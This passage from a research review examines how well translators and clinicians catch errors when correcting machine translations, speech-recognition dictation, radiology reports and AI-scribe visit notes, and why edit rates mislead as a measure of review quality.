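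One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in an earlier round, to approximate a very good error detector. A third saw highlights from a model trained on human error annotations. The fourth saw highlights on words where the translation system's own probabilities indicated uncertainty.

They also planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a deleted "no". Other professionals later counted all the errors in a sample of 148 segments. The sample's unedited drafts had 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch.

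| Source of highlights | Italian text changed | Italian errors left | Dutch text changed | Dutch errors left | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 98 | 14% | 101 | 44% |
| Other translators' edits | 12% | 44 | 10% | 120 | 63% |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 99 | 9% | 134 | 60% |
| System's own uncertainty | 13% | 119 | 11% | 84 | 60% |

Without highlights, professional translators who could see the source text missed more than half the planted errors. Highlights helped, but translators still left about 40% uncorrected. Better detection alone wouldn't have solved this, because the uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages and translators who saw those highlights still corrected only 60%. One planted error deleted "no" from "no significant differences". Half of the translators without highlights fixed it, but only a third of those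 with uncertainty highlights did, even though the highlights marked the words.

For errors in general, the results are much more mixed. Highlights based on other translators' edits cut the Italian errors by more than half compared with no highlights, but the Dutch group with these highlights left more errors than the group with none. The Dutch translators who used the trained detector left as many errors as the drafts had contained. With only three people in each group, one careless or careful translator can change a figure a lot. The planted errors are somewhat better evidence because each percentage pools six translators, though there were only 13 of these errors.

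Edit rates did not indicate how many errors remained. The Italian translators with the trained detector changed three times as much text as those without highlights but left almost the same number of errors. Every kind of highlight was associated with more editing in Italian and less in Dutch. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may contribute, but individual habits could explain much of this difference. Their statistical analysis indicates that whether a translator edits a segment at all depends heavily on the individual. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing from English into several languages, also shows that the number of unedited sentences varies between translators.

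No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster, and the faster translators did not produce worse work than the slower ones. Most of those who saw highlights said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One complaint was that the highlights were "more of an eye distraction". The results for the planted errors suggest that the highlights helped more than the translators realised.

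### Paying by the edit

Some translation buyers set pay by edit distance, a scheme known as post-edit distance, in which translators earn more for changing more of the draft. Cinquemani, writing for the translation vendor wxrks, reports that many translators expect to earn less this way and prefer the predictability of a per-word rate. wxrks also warns that translators might skip necessary changes to save time or make unnecessary ones to earn more.

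The research on effort also supports the objection that paying by edit distance rewards typing, when much of the work is reading and thinking. A post-editor paid purely by edit distance earns nothing for checking a sentence against the source and finding it correct, almost nothing for finding a wrong digit in a table of figures, and a good amount for rewriting a paragraph that was fine.

Translated, a translation company, bases its *fair rate policy* on time instead. It divides the time a professional spends on a segment by the number of words in it and sets its rates from the average, so they reflect time spent checking as well as typing. Both schemes are still unusual. *Will Pricing Models for Language Services Change?* (Stroman, 2025) quotes an industry newsletter's report of a 2024 survey in which 87% of language companies relied on pricing by the word.

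Translators are unhappy about more than edit-based pay. According to the *translators work related quality of life survey report 2025*, translators who do more post-editing tend to rate the fairness of their pay, their control at work and their general wellbeing lower. They also tend to enjoy post-editing more, perhaps because people who dislike it avoid it if they can.

### From translations to notes and reports

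Translators have an unusually good record to check a draft against, because the source text contains everything the translation should say and they can go through it line by line to find omissions. A doctor reviewing a visit note often has only memory. Retained error rates from translation therefore can't simply be applied to clinical notes.

In an earlier experiment closer to the doctor's situation, Koponen and Salmi had 48 people correct Finnish machine translations without seeing the English. The hardest passages to repair often had missing or wrong words, or wrong word endings that obscured how the parts of the sentence related. Nearly half of the edited sentences still contained language errors, such as faulty punctuation. A reader can find these without the source, so the missing English can't have been the only problem.

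Doctors have one advantage over most translators: they took part in the events the document describes. The experts who corrected translations of their own abstracts also had firsthand knowledge and caught more errors than the translators did, but they had the English text as well.

The evidence on needless editing probably carries over better to doctors' notes, because rewording a correct sentence doesn't depend on having a source text. In the studies by Minder and colleagues and by Koponen and Salmi, between a quarter and just over a third of edits changed text that was already acceptable. Doctors also have reason to reword a draft, because the note goes out under their name. A hospital that counted every edit as a corrected error would overestimate both how bad the drafts were and how much review improved them.

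## Speech recognition errors in signed notes and radiology reports

Doctors corrected machine-written text long before language models could draft a note. According to *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015), radiologists have used speech recognition since 1981, with early claims of up to 99% accuracy. By 2018, 85% of US radiology practices used it (Chaudhari, Liu and Chen, 2022).

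A dictation draft is supposed to contain the words the doctor spoke, so the audio is an almost complete record to check it against, like the source text in translation. Comparing the two won't catch a mistake the doctor made while dictating.

### Front-end and back-end dictation

In front-end dictation, the doctor speaks into a text field in the patient's record, corrects the words that appear and saves the note. Nobody else edits it. In back-end dictation, the doctor makes a recording, software turns it into text, and a professional transcriptionist edits the text before the doctor reviews and signs it. The transcriptionist listens to the recording while editing and marks a blank wherever the speech is unintelligible, but the doctor usually reviews the text from memory, without the audio.

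Hospitals have moved towards front-end dictation. Radiology departments dropped transcriptionists because of their cost, according to AuntMinnie's *Errors in reports are a 'sleeping giant of a problem'*. Zhou reports in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* that front-end dictation became the main type at both hospital systems in a 2015 to 2019 project. The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits US hospitals, still prefers a third-party editor and warns that doctors who edit their own dictation often don't review it carefully.

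### Errors from dictation to signature

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 back-end notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado with the same transcription service. For each note, a pharmacy or medical student played the recording repeatedly at different speeds to produce a reference transcript. Annotators then compared this transcript with the software's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note.

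| | Draft | After transcriptionist | Signed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or a lawsuit.

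The signed notes had 7,833 fewer errors than the drafts, and 98% of that reduction came at the transcriptionist's stage. The doctors then reduced the remaining 461 errors by 133, or 29%. These are net figures because both groups could also introduce errors, as when one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him".

The 29% is a poor guide to how well doctors would correct an unedited draft, since someone had already removed the easy errors. Doctors removed about half of the clinically significant errors and 27% of the rest. They cut the remaining errors in office notes from 128 to 53, but those in discharge summaries only from 195 to 163 and those in operative notes from 138 to 112. Doctors may have corrected office notes more thoroughly because they expect to rely on them at the patient's next visit.

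Medication errors fell from 15 to six when doctors reviewed the notes, but the number of errors in physical examinations, laboratory tests and imaging results stayed at 21. One signed note has "grown mass" instead of "groin mass". For another note, the doctor dictated oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, perhaps because the order still made sense without it. Dropped words made up 35% of the errors in the drafts and 41% of those in the signed notes, which is consistent with omissions being harder to spot.

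Some doctors probably signed notes without reading them. Sixteen signed notes still contained blanks left by the transcriptionist, which appear as question marks and underscores and are easy to notice without the audio. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant. The median time between a note's return and its signature was 23 hours and 25 minutes, but this includes time in a queue and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

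Doctors added information to 27% of the notes, deleted some from 17% and made stylistic changes to 33%, so an edit rate would have reflected many changes unrelated to recognition errors.

Fewer errors in the drafts didn't lead to fewer errors in the signed notes either. Drafts averaged 7.6 errors per 100 words at one institution and 6.6 at the other, a gap that could be due to chance. Signed notes had 0.2 errors per 100 words at the first institution and 0.6 at the second. Only one institution supplied office notes, which may explain part of the gap in signed notes.

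The true number of errors is probably higher than the table shows. When two annotators independently marked a subset of 33 versions, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. They were looking for errors and had a reference transcript, which a doctor signing a note usually lacks.

### Correcting the text alone

There is less evidence on front-end dictation. As part of the same project, Zhou recorded ten doctors on video while they created notes about fictional patients. The doctors corrected 37 of the software's 63 errors (59%). Eight of the corrected errors involved medical terms. The 26 that remained were all in ordinary words or punctuation, but that category includes negation, so some could have reversed the meaning of a sentence.

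When asked afterwards which errors were most common, eight of the ten doctors mentioned names and six mentioned medication names, but the largest group in the videos was short words such as pronouns and articles. A doctor who checks every drug name and skims the rest may miss an error involving a short word such as "no".

The same ten doctors left 57 errors in notes they typed and 30 in notes they dictated, a difference that could be due to chance. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Speech Recognition Software Errors* (2018) reports that an Australian emergency department experiment by Hodgson and colleagues found the opposite, with 138 errors using speech recognition and 32 using keyboard and mouse, and that dictation was also 18% slower. Hodgson and colleagues thought poor integration between the software and the record system might explain some of the extra errors. So it isn't clear that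 front-end dictation is less accurate than typing. Dictation with a transcriptionist may be slightly more accurate than typing, because Zhou and colleagues had previously found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, compared with 0.3 in the signed dictated ones.

Goss and colleagues looked at 100 notes that emergency doctors dictated in the first half of 2012. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the notes averaged 1.3 errors, 71% had at least one error and 15% had at least one critical error. In Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks*, Goss said that most clinicians believe the error rates are lower than they are, and blamed the errors on time pressure rather than carelessness.

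Some doctors dictate first and edit later, without a transcriptionist. Lybarger, Ostendorf and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes*, studied 649 hospital progress notes that nine doctors dictated into portable devices on their rounds and finished at a computer. The doctors added 40% of the words in the final notes while editing. Short edits, of the kind that corrects a misheard word, accounted for only 6% of the words in the final notes, and longer edits accounted for the other 34%. More than half of the words added in longer edits were in the assessment and plan. Three doctors did most of the copying from earlier notes.

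Short edits likely to affect accuracy, such as changes to numbers, medical terms or negation, involved only about 3% of the dictated words. The overall edit rate therefore mostly measured how much of the note the doctors still had to write after dictating. The rate also varied by doctor. Two of the nine wrote 60% of the notes and accounted for 87% of the words in short edits, while another dictated whole notes and changed very little. That doctor may have dictated more clearly or checked less, but the researchers couldn't count retained errors because they hadn't kept the audio.

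### Signed radiology reports

The largest count of errors in signed documents comes from the Mayo Clinic, where radiologists edited their own dictation. *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, 2015) covers 213,977 signed reports by 147 radiologists, which 13 transcriptionists proofread over 40 months. They found errors in 9.7% of the reports: 1.9% of all reports had at least one "material" error, and 7.8% had only immaterial ones, meaning misspellings or stray or missing words that didn't obscure the meaning.

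The 1.9% figure probably underestimates the share of reports with serious errors. The transcriptionists classed an error as material if they couldn't readily work out the intended meaning from the report, and the paper mentions no check against the audio or the scans. They would have caught a garbled phrase but missed "left" written for "right" throughout a report. AuntMinnie quotes the radiologist Michael McNamara's complaint that the software inserts or drops a "no", which often leaves a sentence that reads normally.

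In nearly half of the reports with errors, the worst error was a misspelling. Speech recognition software rarely misspells a word because it can only produce words in its dictionary. Ringler and colleagues infer from this that many radiologists were typing parts of their reports. If so, the radiologists introduced most of these misspellings themselves, and the typing that produced them would have counted as review in an edit rate.

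Error rates varied significantly between radiologists and types of examination. The odds of an error were 3.7 times as high for cross-sectional scans, such as CT, as for plain X-rays, perhaps because the reports are longer, though the researchers didn't track length. The odds were 1.9 times as high for procedures as for diagnostic examinations, and about 1.6 times as high when a radiologist was reinterpreting a scan from elsewhere. New microphones made no clear difference. The overall error rate fell by 4.3% during the project. Ringler and colleagues suggest this may be due to regular feedback, but they had no comparison group without feedback.

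A smaller study at the University of Michigan found serious errors far more often. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors* describes how Quint and colleagues compared 256 CT reports with the scans and found 59 with errors that could convey wrong or confusing information, including left-right swaps and wrong measurements. The reports were long and complex and mostly concerned patients with known or suspected cancer, so the rate would probably be lower for routine work. Checking the scans must also have exposed errors that proofreading alone would miss.

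The Michigan radiologists didn't know how common these errors were. Of the 88 who answered a survey, 55 estimated that no more than 10% of the department's reports contained confusing errors, and most put their own rate below 5%. One colleague then checked 100 of their own reports, chosen at random, and found significant errors in 25%.

Basma and colleagues' study of breast imaging reports found at least one major error in 23% of those made with speech recognition, compared with 4% of those a human transcriptionist typed from a recording, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *errors 8 times more likely in automated speech recognition reports*. After adjusting for the radiologist's rank and native language and the type of scan, the researchers estimated that speech recognition reports were eight times as likely to contain a major error.

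Timing may contribute to the gap. AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* quotes the researchers as saying that radiologists check these reports immediately after dictating, and that waiting six to 24 hours might help. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that people tend to see the words they have just dictated, whatever is on the screen. Clinicians who wait to check a visit note, however, also forget what the patient said. Delay should do less harm in radiology because the radiologist can reopen the scan, but the benefit of waiting is so far only a suggestion.

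### Malpractice claims

Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*, found that speech recognition contributed to harm in nine of 51,000 closed malpractice claims, Relias Media reports. It wasn't the direct cause in any of the nine, though the number of such cases had risen over time. Claims are a poor way to count retained errors, because an error appears among them only if it harms someone, the patient or family makes a claim, and an investigator connects the harm to the dictation.

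The best-known case involved an unsigned draft for a woman with diabetes who was moving from a hospital to a rehabilitation facility. The doctor had dictated 8 units of insulin, but the software transcribed it as 80, according to *Shortcomings in Speech-Recognition Technology* in the Journal of AHIMA. A transcriptionist and quality reviewers all missed the error. A nurse then took the dose from the unsigned draft because the signed transfer orders weren't available. The patient received the overdose and died. In 2012, a jury awarded her family $140 million in punitive damages. The jury held the hospital and three transcription companies responsible, but not the doctor.

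Even a perfect review would have come too late to help this patient. The same could happen with the notes Zhou and colleagues studied, because some stayed unsigned for weeks or months while other staff could read them.

### "Dictated but not read"

Some doctors add a line to the record warning that it may contain errors. The bluntest version is "dictated but not read". Patient Safety Solutions presumes its purpose is to make notes available sooner, and objects that someone may act on an error before the doctor corrects it. Doctors who use the phrase are open about the fact that nobody has checked the text, but they also admit that they can't vouch for the note's accuracy. CMS requires hospitals to have authors vouch for the accuracy of their notes.

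Other disclaimers attribute errors to the software. Readers of one, quoted by the law firm Horty Springer (2016), are asked to "disregard these errors", although the disclaimer cannot identify which words are wrong. Readers of another, in The Joint Commission's safety notice, are asked to use context to recognise wrong words. A reader can work out from context that "sing-along transplant" means "single lung transplant", an example from Journal of AHIMA, but may not be able to tell that a procedure recorded as "not successful" was a success. The doctor who dictated the note is much better placed to catch that error than the next reader.

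Horty Springer cites guidance from a Medicare contractor that these disclaimers don't remove the signer's responsibility. The firm argues that they probably increase the risk of liability, because a patient's lawyer can use one as evidence that the doctor was too busy to check the note or didn't care. Its only support for this is an anonymous message-board post about what lawyers think, and it cites no verdict. The health system Beaumont Health also asked its doctors to delete disclaimers from their templates. The message, from Zimmie, Tu and Beydoun, said that disclaimers offer no legal protection and draw attention to possible errors. Deleting a disclaimer doesn't correct any errors, and readers are no longer warned that the note may contain them.

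### Newer software

The error rates above are for software from about 2006 to 2016. For later systems, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) cites a review that found word error rates from 0.1% in controlled dictation to over 50% in conversations with several speakers. At 0.1%, drafts of about 500 words, the average length in the 2016 sample, would average one error for every two drafts, instead of nearly 40 in each.

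The 32 studies in Atiku and colleagues' review go back as far as 2008 and include the 7.4% figure from 2016, so the review doesn't give a clear picture of current software. It also lists 71% among the word error rates, but that figure is the share of Goss and colleagues' emergency notes that contained any error. More importantly, a word error rate describes only the draft, so it can't tell us how many errors a doctor will miss when there are only a few to find. The review also found little research linking accuracy to patient safety or diagnosis.

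Software could also look for the errors, but the results from Zhou's project show that this is hard in a nearly clean note. The best model flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, and 72% of its flags were right. About half of the test sentences contained errors, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a third of the correct ones. In a 50-sentence note with one error, that would mean around 17 false alarms. A second method looked for words that fit the sentence but not the patient, such as the diuretic Lasix in place of lithium for someone with bipolar disorder. It found only 23% of the errors. Both methods predate today's language models, which would presumably do better.

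Conversation is still much harder for speech recognition than dictation. Patients often answer questions with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", and Atiku and colleagues report that Google and Amazon systems got such sounds wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by deleting or distorting them. A doctor dictating a note would say "the patient denies chest pain", but in a recorded consultation the only evidence of the denial may be an "uh-uh" that is missing from the transcript.

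## Visit notes drafted from recorded consultations

A doctor who dictates a note has already decided what belongs in it, whereas ambient scribe software has only the conversation to work from. The software has to select, arrange and phrase the content, so a draft can be wrong even if the transcript is perfect.

### From conversation to draft

When a doctor asks, "Do you have black stool?" and the patient says no, the scribe has to catch the short answer, attribute it to the patient and write "patient denies melena" in the right section of the note. One clinician at the University of California, Irvine, complained to Guo and colleagues that the scribe would write "black stool" instead.

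People also correct themselves as they talk, and Kuhn warns that the draft may keep the earlier statement. Clinicians at UC Irvine had seen this happen with patients' accounts of their symptoms. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *One note in three* that two commercial scribes recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

A scribe can also present what a patient said as something the doctor saw. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes, and two of the three wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The draft still described the patient's rash in a physical examination section.

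Most scribes can't read the patient's chart directly, according to Guo and colleagues, so they can't check a name against it. Interpreters can also introduce errors. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which used simulated visits, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and another carried 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe carried over eight and the second all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language hears only the interpreter's version, so the mistaken note will match what the doctor remembers.

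### Edits and errors at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report a median edit rate of 9.0% for the 960 notes with usable data. The middle half fell between 2.5% and 21.9%, and physicians did not edit 143 notes (14.9%). Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians' comments in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) also vary, with some describing minimal editing and others finding editing a burden.

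Taylor and colleagues describe the 9.0% as the share of AI-generated words that physicians changed. But the vendor's formula also counts words that physicians added and divides by the length of the final note, so a physician who kept every word of a draft could still have a high edit rate.

The physicians also rated 356 drafts of their own visit notes for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form.

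| Error reported in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information included by mistake or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About 32% of the drafts had at least one of these errors, and 5.3% had a serious one, meaning a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of potential harm. Serious errors included a wrong dose in the treatment plan and a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, either of which would take only a few words to fix.

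Physicians edited 85% of notes and found errors in 32%, but these figures come from different samples, and Taylor and colleagues didn't compare edits with errors note by note. If the samples were alike, physicians edited at least half of all notes without finding an error in them.

Specialties that edited more did not always report more errors. Ear, nose and throat doctors found nothing wrong in the 26 drafts they rated, yet their median edit rate was 34.4%, compared with 8.3% for family doctors, who did find errors. Only three ear, nose and throat doctors took part, and their edit rate is based on just 21 notes, so the difference could easily reflect how those three like their notes written.

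Clinicians in Hawaii described a similar amount of editing. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, asked users of Abridge's scribe to assess 494 notes. The clinicians reported that 21.1% needed no editing and that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. They rated 86.6% of the drafts favourably for accuracy. These are the clinicians' own estimates, and the accuracy ratings can't account for errors they missed.

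### Additions in a Melbourne emergency department

Doctors at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne deleted very little of their drafts but added a lot. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) collected the transcript, draft and final note for 248 emergency visits over four weeks in 2025. Of the 63 doctors with access to the scribe, 20 used it. They could use it to record the consultation, dictate to it, or do both, for example by recording the patient's history and then dictating the examination.

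The scribe drafted about 44,500 words. The doctors added 18,140 and deleted 2,274. These counts give very different impressions depending on the measure.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Retention rate | 95% |
| Words added or deleted ÷ words in the drafts | 46% |
| Words added ÷ words in the final notes | 30% or 34% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% retention for these notes, even though the doctors still wrote about a third of the final text.

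The last row has two results because the paper's totals don't quite add up. The drafted words plus the additions minus the deletions come to about 60,500, but the paper gives 54,140 words for the final notes. If the doctors deleted the missing 6,300 words, retention would be about 81%. But the medians were 50 words added per note and none deleted, which suggests that deletions were rare.

Most of what the doctors added had already come up in the consultation. Akhlaghi and colleagues used language-model software to check each addition against the transcript, and it found a match for 722 of 872 (83%). The share was highest, at 95%, in the section for the doctor's impression of what was wrong. So the doctors were mostly adding information that the scribe had but left out.

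Some of the 722 additions may have been corrections instead, because replacing a wrong word can count as both a deletion and an addition. But there were only 271 deletions, so if each matched at most one addition, at least 451 additions replaced nothing. Some additions may also have repeated information from another part of the draft.

The doctors clearly noticed many omissions, although these are among the hardest errors to spot. It may have helped that they had just seen the patient, or that they had dictated part of the note themselves and remembered what they had said.

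The paper's main finding is that the scribe cut documentation time by 41% for a doctor with average typing speed. This figure is modelled on about 45 seconds to read each draft, with no time for checking it against the transcript. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that pace, editing the 248 notes would have taken 18.6 hours, longer than the 17.4 hours that Akhlaghi and colleagues allow for typing them from scratch. The notes in the simulation may have been longer or harder to edit, but the claimed saving depends on quick review.

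### Light and heavy editors at UC Irvine

UC Irvine researchers have published some of the largest comparisons of drafts and final notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 71,173 note sections from 34,726 visits. The researchers used a dictionary of everyday terms and their clinical equivalents to count both kinds of term before and after editing. Both counts fell by nearly 30%. Clinicians at UC Irvine seem to have cut long drafts, whereas the Melbourne doctors added to short ones.

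The researchers then used an algorithm to group 207 clinicians by how much these counts changed. It classed 175 as moderate editors, 28 as heavy editors and four as minimal editors. On average, the number of everyday terms per section fell by about 17 for moderate editors and 133 for heavy ones. Clinicians' specialties didn't clearly explain which group they were in.

The number of dictionary terms did not change in the four minimal editors' notes, but these editors may still have made edits, since correcting a dose would probably leave that number the same.

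The amount of editing also varied by section.

| Section | Everyday terms deleted per note | Share of everyday terms deleted | Clinical terms added per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 18.8 | 43.5% | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 13.2 | 34.7% | 9.2 |
| Results | 5.3 | 73.1% | 1.6 |
| Physical exam | 3.4 | 59.4% | 2.2 |

Clinicians deleted the most terms from the history section, but the largest proportion of a section's terms from the results. They added the most clinical terms to the assessment and plan, which was also the most intensively edited section in an earlier analysis that Guo and colleagues summarise. That section contains the doctor's reasoning, much of which the doctor may not say in front of the patient.

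Guo and colleagues read 713 edits from 200 edited notes and sorted them into categories, which could overlap. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 7% swapped everyday language for medical terms or the reverse, and 4% changed how certain a statement sounded.

Some of these edits seem to correct plain errors. One clinician changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump BID" to "500 mg BID" (twice a day). Another changed a hospitalisation to an emergency department visit. But the researchers had no audio and didn't check whether the drafts or final notes were right, so they couldn't count how many edits corrected an error or introduced one. Agreement between the coders was also only moderate.

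### More hedging, or just more words

Doctors often hedge a diagnosis with words such as "likely" or "possibly". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied changes to this language in 62,811 note sections at UC Irvine. Where clinicians reworded a sentence, the replaced text contained 6,990 hedging terms and the new text 10,381. By the researchers' scoring, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain.

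However, the new wording was also longer. Based on the paper's average lengths, hedging terms rose from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words, so most of the increase could come from the extra text. Adding text of any kind is also more likely to make a section score as less certain, because the researchers' list has 386 terms that express uncertainty and only 46 that express certainty. The list also includes "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt.

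The most common single substitution, "likely" to "possibly", is better evidence of caution, but it occurred only 71 times. The main comparison also left out whole sentences that clinicians deleted or added, which far outnumbered reworded ones.

### Why clinicians edit

Guo and colleagues also interviewed 30 UC Irvine clinicians about their reasons for editing. Accuracy was the reason that came up least often.

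| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Professional style and easier reading | 26 |
| Specialty detail and completeness | 25 |
| Billing, legal and evidentiary requirements | 25 |
| Accuracy | 17 |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because adding something the draft left out counts as completeness in this table. One clinician mostly added symptoms that the patient had denied and the scribe had missed. Others said that drafts included a fractured wrist but not the location of the break, or reduced a discussion of specific side effects to the word "risks".

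The accuracy problems could be serious. One specialist prescribed a drug for overactive bladder, and the draft made it look like an inappropriate treatment for recurrent urinary infections. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy orders, and the note included that discussion.

Specialists often found the drafts too generic. One said they "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". A psychiatry clinician called the drafts of the assessment and plan "severely lacking", because the job involves inferring what patients mean as well as recording what they say.

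Clinicians also edited drafts to meet billing and legal requirements. A neurosurgeon had to show that a patient had tried physical therapy for a certain number of weeks before the insurer would approve an operation. Oncology clinicians listed more detail about a patient's consent than they would naturally say during the visit. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the diagnosis changed. Edits like these can be necessary even if the draft matches the conversation.

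Some clinicians had also changed how they talk so that the scribe would capture more. They said aloud which arm had the rash, narrated examinations as they performed them or summarised the plan at the end of the visit. This probably lowers the edit rate, but partly because clinicians do some of the work during the consultation instead of when editing the note. Some used the scribe only for the sections they trusted it to draft, which would lower the edit rate for those sections.

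Nearly all the participants had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. Clinicians who tried it and stopped using it might have ranked accuracy higher.

### Edits with no support in the recording

Clinicians also make edits that nothing in the scribe's inputs supports. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one such edit. They ran a language-model tagger on the notes from Abridge's 30,000 visits, and it flagged 57% of them. One researcher then checked 20 notes by hand and judged 80% of them to be true cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 45.6%.

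That estimate is rough. With only 20 notes checked, sampling error alone gives a range from about a third to just over half. The estimate also leaves out any unsupported edits in notes that the tagger didn't flag, which would make the true figure higher.

In Melbourne, 150 of the 872 additions (17%) had no match in the transcript. This figure doesn't conflict with Abridge's estimate, because Abridge counted notes rather than individual additions, and the 150 additions could have been spread over as many as 60% of the Melbourne notes.

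Edits that the recording doesn't support may still be accurate, but an auditor with only the audio couldn't tell a late test result from something the doctor misremembered. A full audit of signed notes would therefore also need the patient's chart and, for some edits, the doctor's explanation.

### Errors in drafts and errors in signed notes

Most published error rates for ambient scribes are for drafts. Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of 565 drafts from three scribes. AI models searched the drafts for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. Common errors included wrong allergy and medication information and invented details about the patient's identity. The scribes had no patient records to work from, and excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

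The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample, the models upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

Two clinicians checked some of the results and agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw. One of them, a physician on the research team, also reviewed nine possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine genuine. The 31.3% figure may therefore be too low by a clinician's standard.

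Differences in method may also explain why estimates of omissions vary. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues instead measured the share of notes with omissions and found 15.4%, close to the 18% that physicians reported at UC Davis.

Notes that doctors write themselves also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite an AI scribe vendor's evaluation that found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. NEJM Clinician describes a comparison led by the Veterans Health Administration, in which 11 AI scribes and human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Fox and colleagues report that the human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. But the scribes' notes in that comparison were unreviewed, whereas clinicians are supposed to review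 drafts before they enter patients' records.

None of these studies checked signed notes against the audio to count the errors left in them, and a search found no others that did. Papers sometimes cite evidence from other kinds of document instead. O'Kane and colleagues write that human review makes a meaningful difference, and cite the fall in clinically significant errors in the 2016 dictation study. That study is weak evidence about a doctor who reviews a scribe's draft alone and from memory, because a transcriptionist with the audio made most of the corrections.

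In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 draft discharge notes found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One fabrication is too few to give a reliable correction rate.

As a rough estimate from the UC Davis figures, if the untouched notes contained errors as often as the drafts that physicians rated, almost 5% of all final notes would be untouched notes with an error, and about 0.8% would be untouched notes with a serious one. The true figures could be much lower, because physicians may have left those notes alone after checking them and finding nothing wrong. Errors that physicians missed in the notes they did edit would add to the total.

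The Melbourne researchers came closest to being able to count retained errors, because they had the transcript, draft and final note for all 248 visits. They used the transcripts to classify what the doctors added. They could also have counted the omissions that the doctors overlooked by checking the transcripts for important information missing from the final notes. Hospitals that want to do this may have to act quickly, since Abridge deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days in the Hawaii pilot.

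## Hospital summaries and supervised consultation notes

A visit note covers one conversation, but a discharge summary may condense dozens of notes by different people for the patient's next doctor. The hospital keeps the patient's chart, so a reviewer can check the draft against it long after the stay, but reading a whole chart is slow.

The doctor who signs a summary may also barely know the patient. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, found AI-drafted summaries especially helpful for complex patients she first met shortly before discharge, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which mattered for follow-up care and could easily have gone unmentioned. But a doctor who learns about a patient from the draft can't rely on memory to catch its mistakes.

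### Three minutes per summary at NYU Langone

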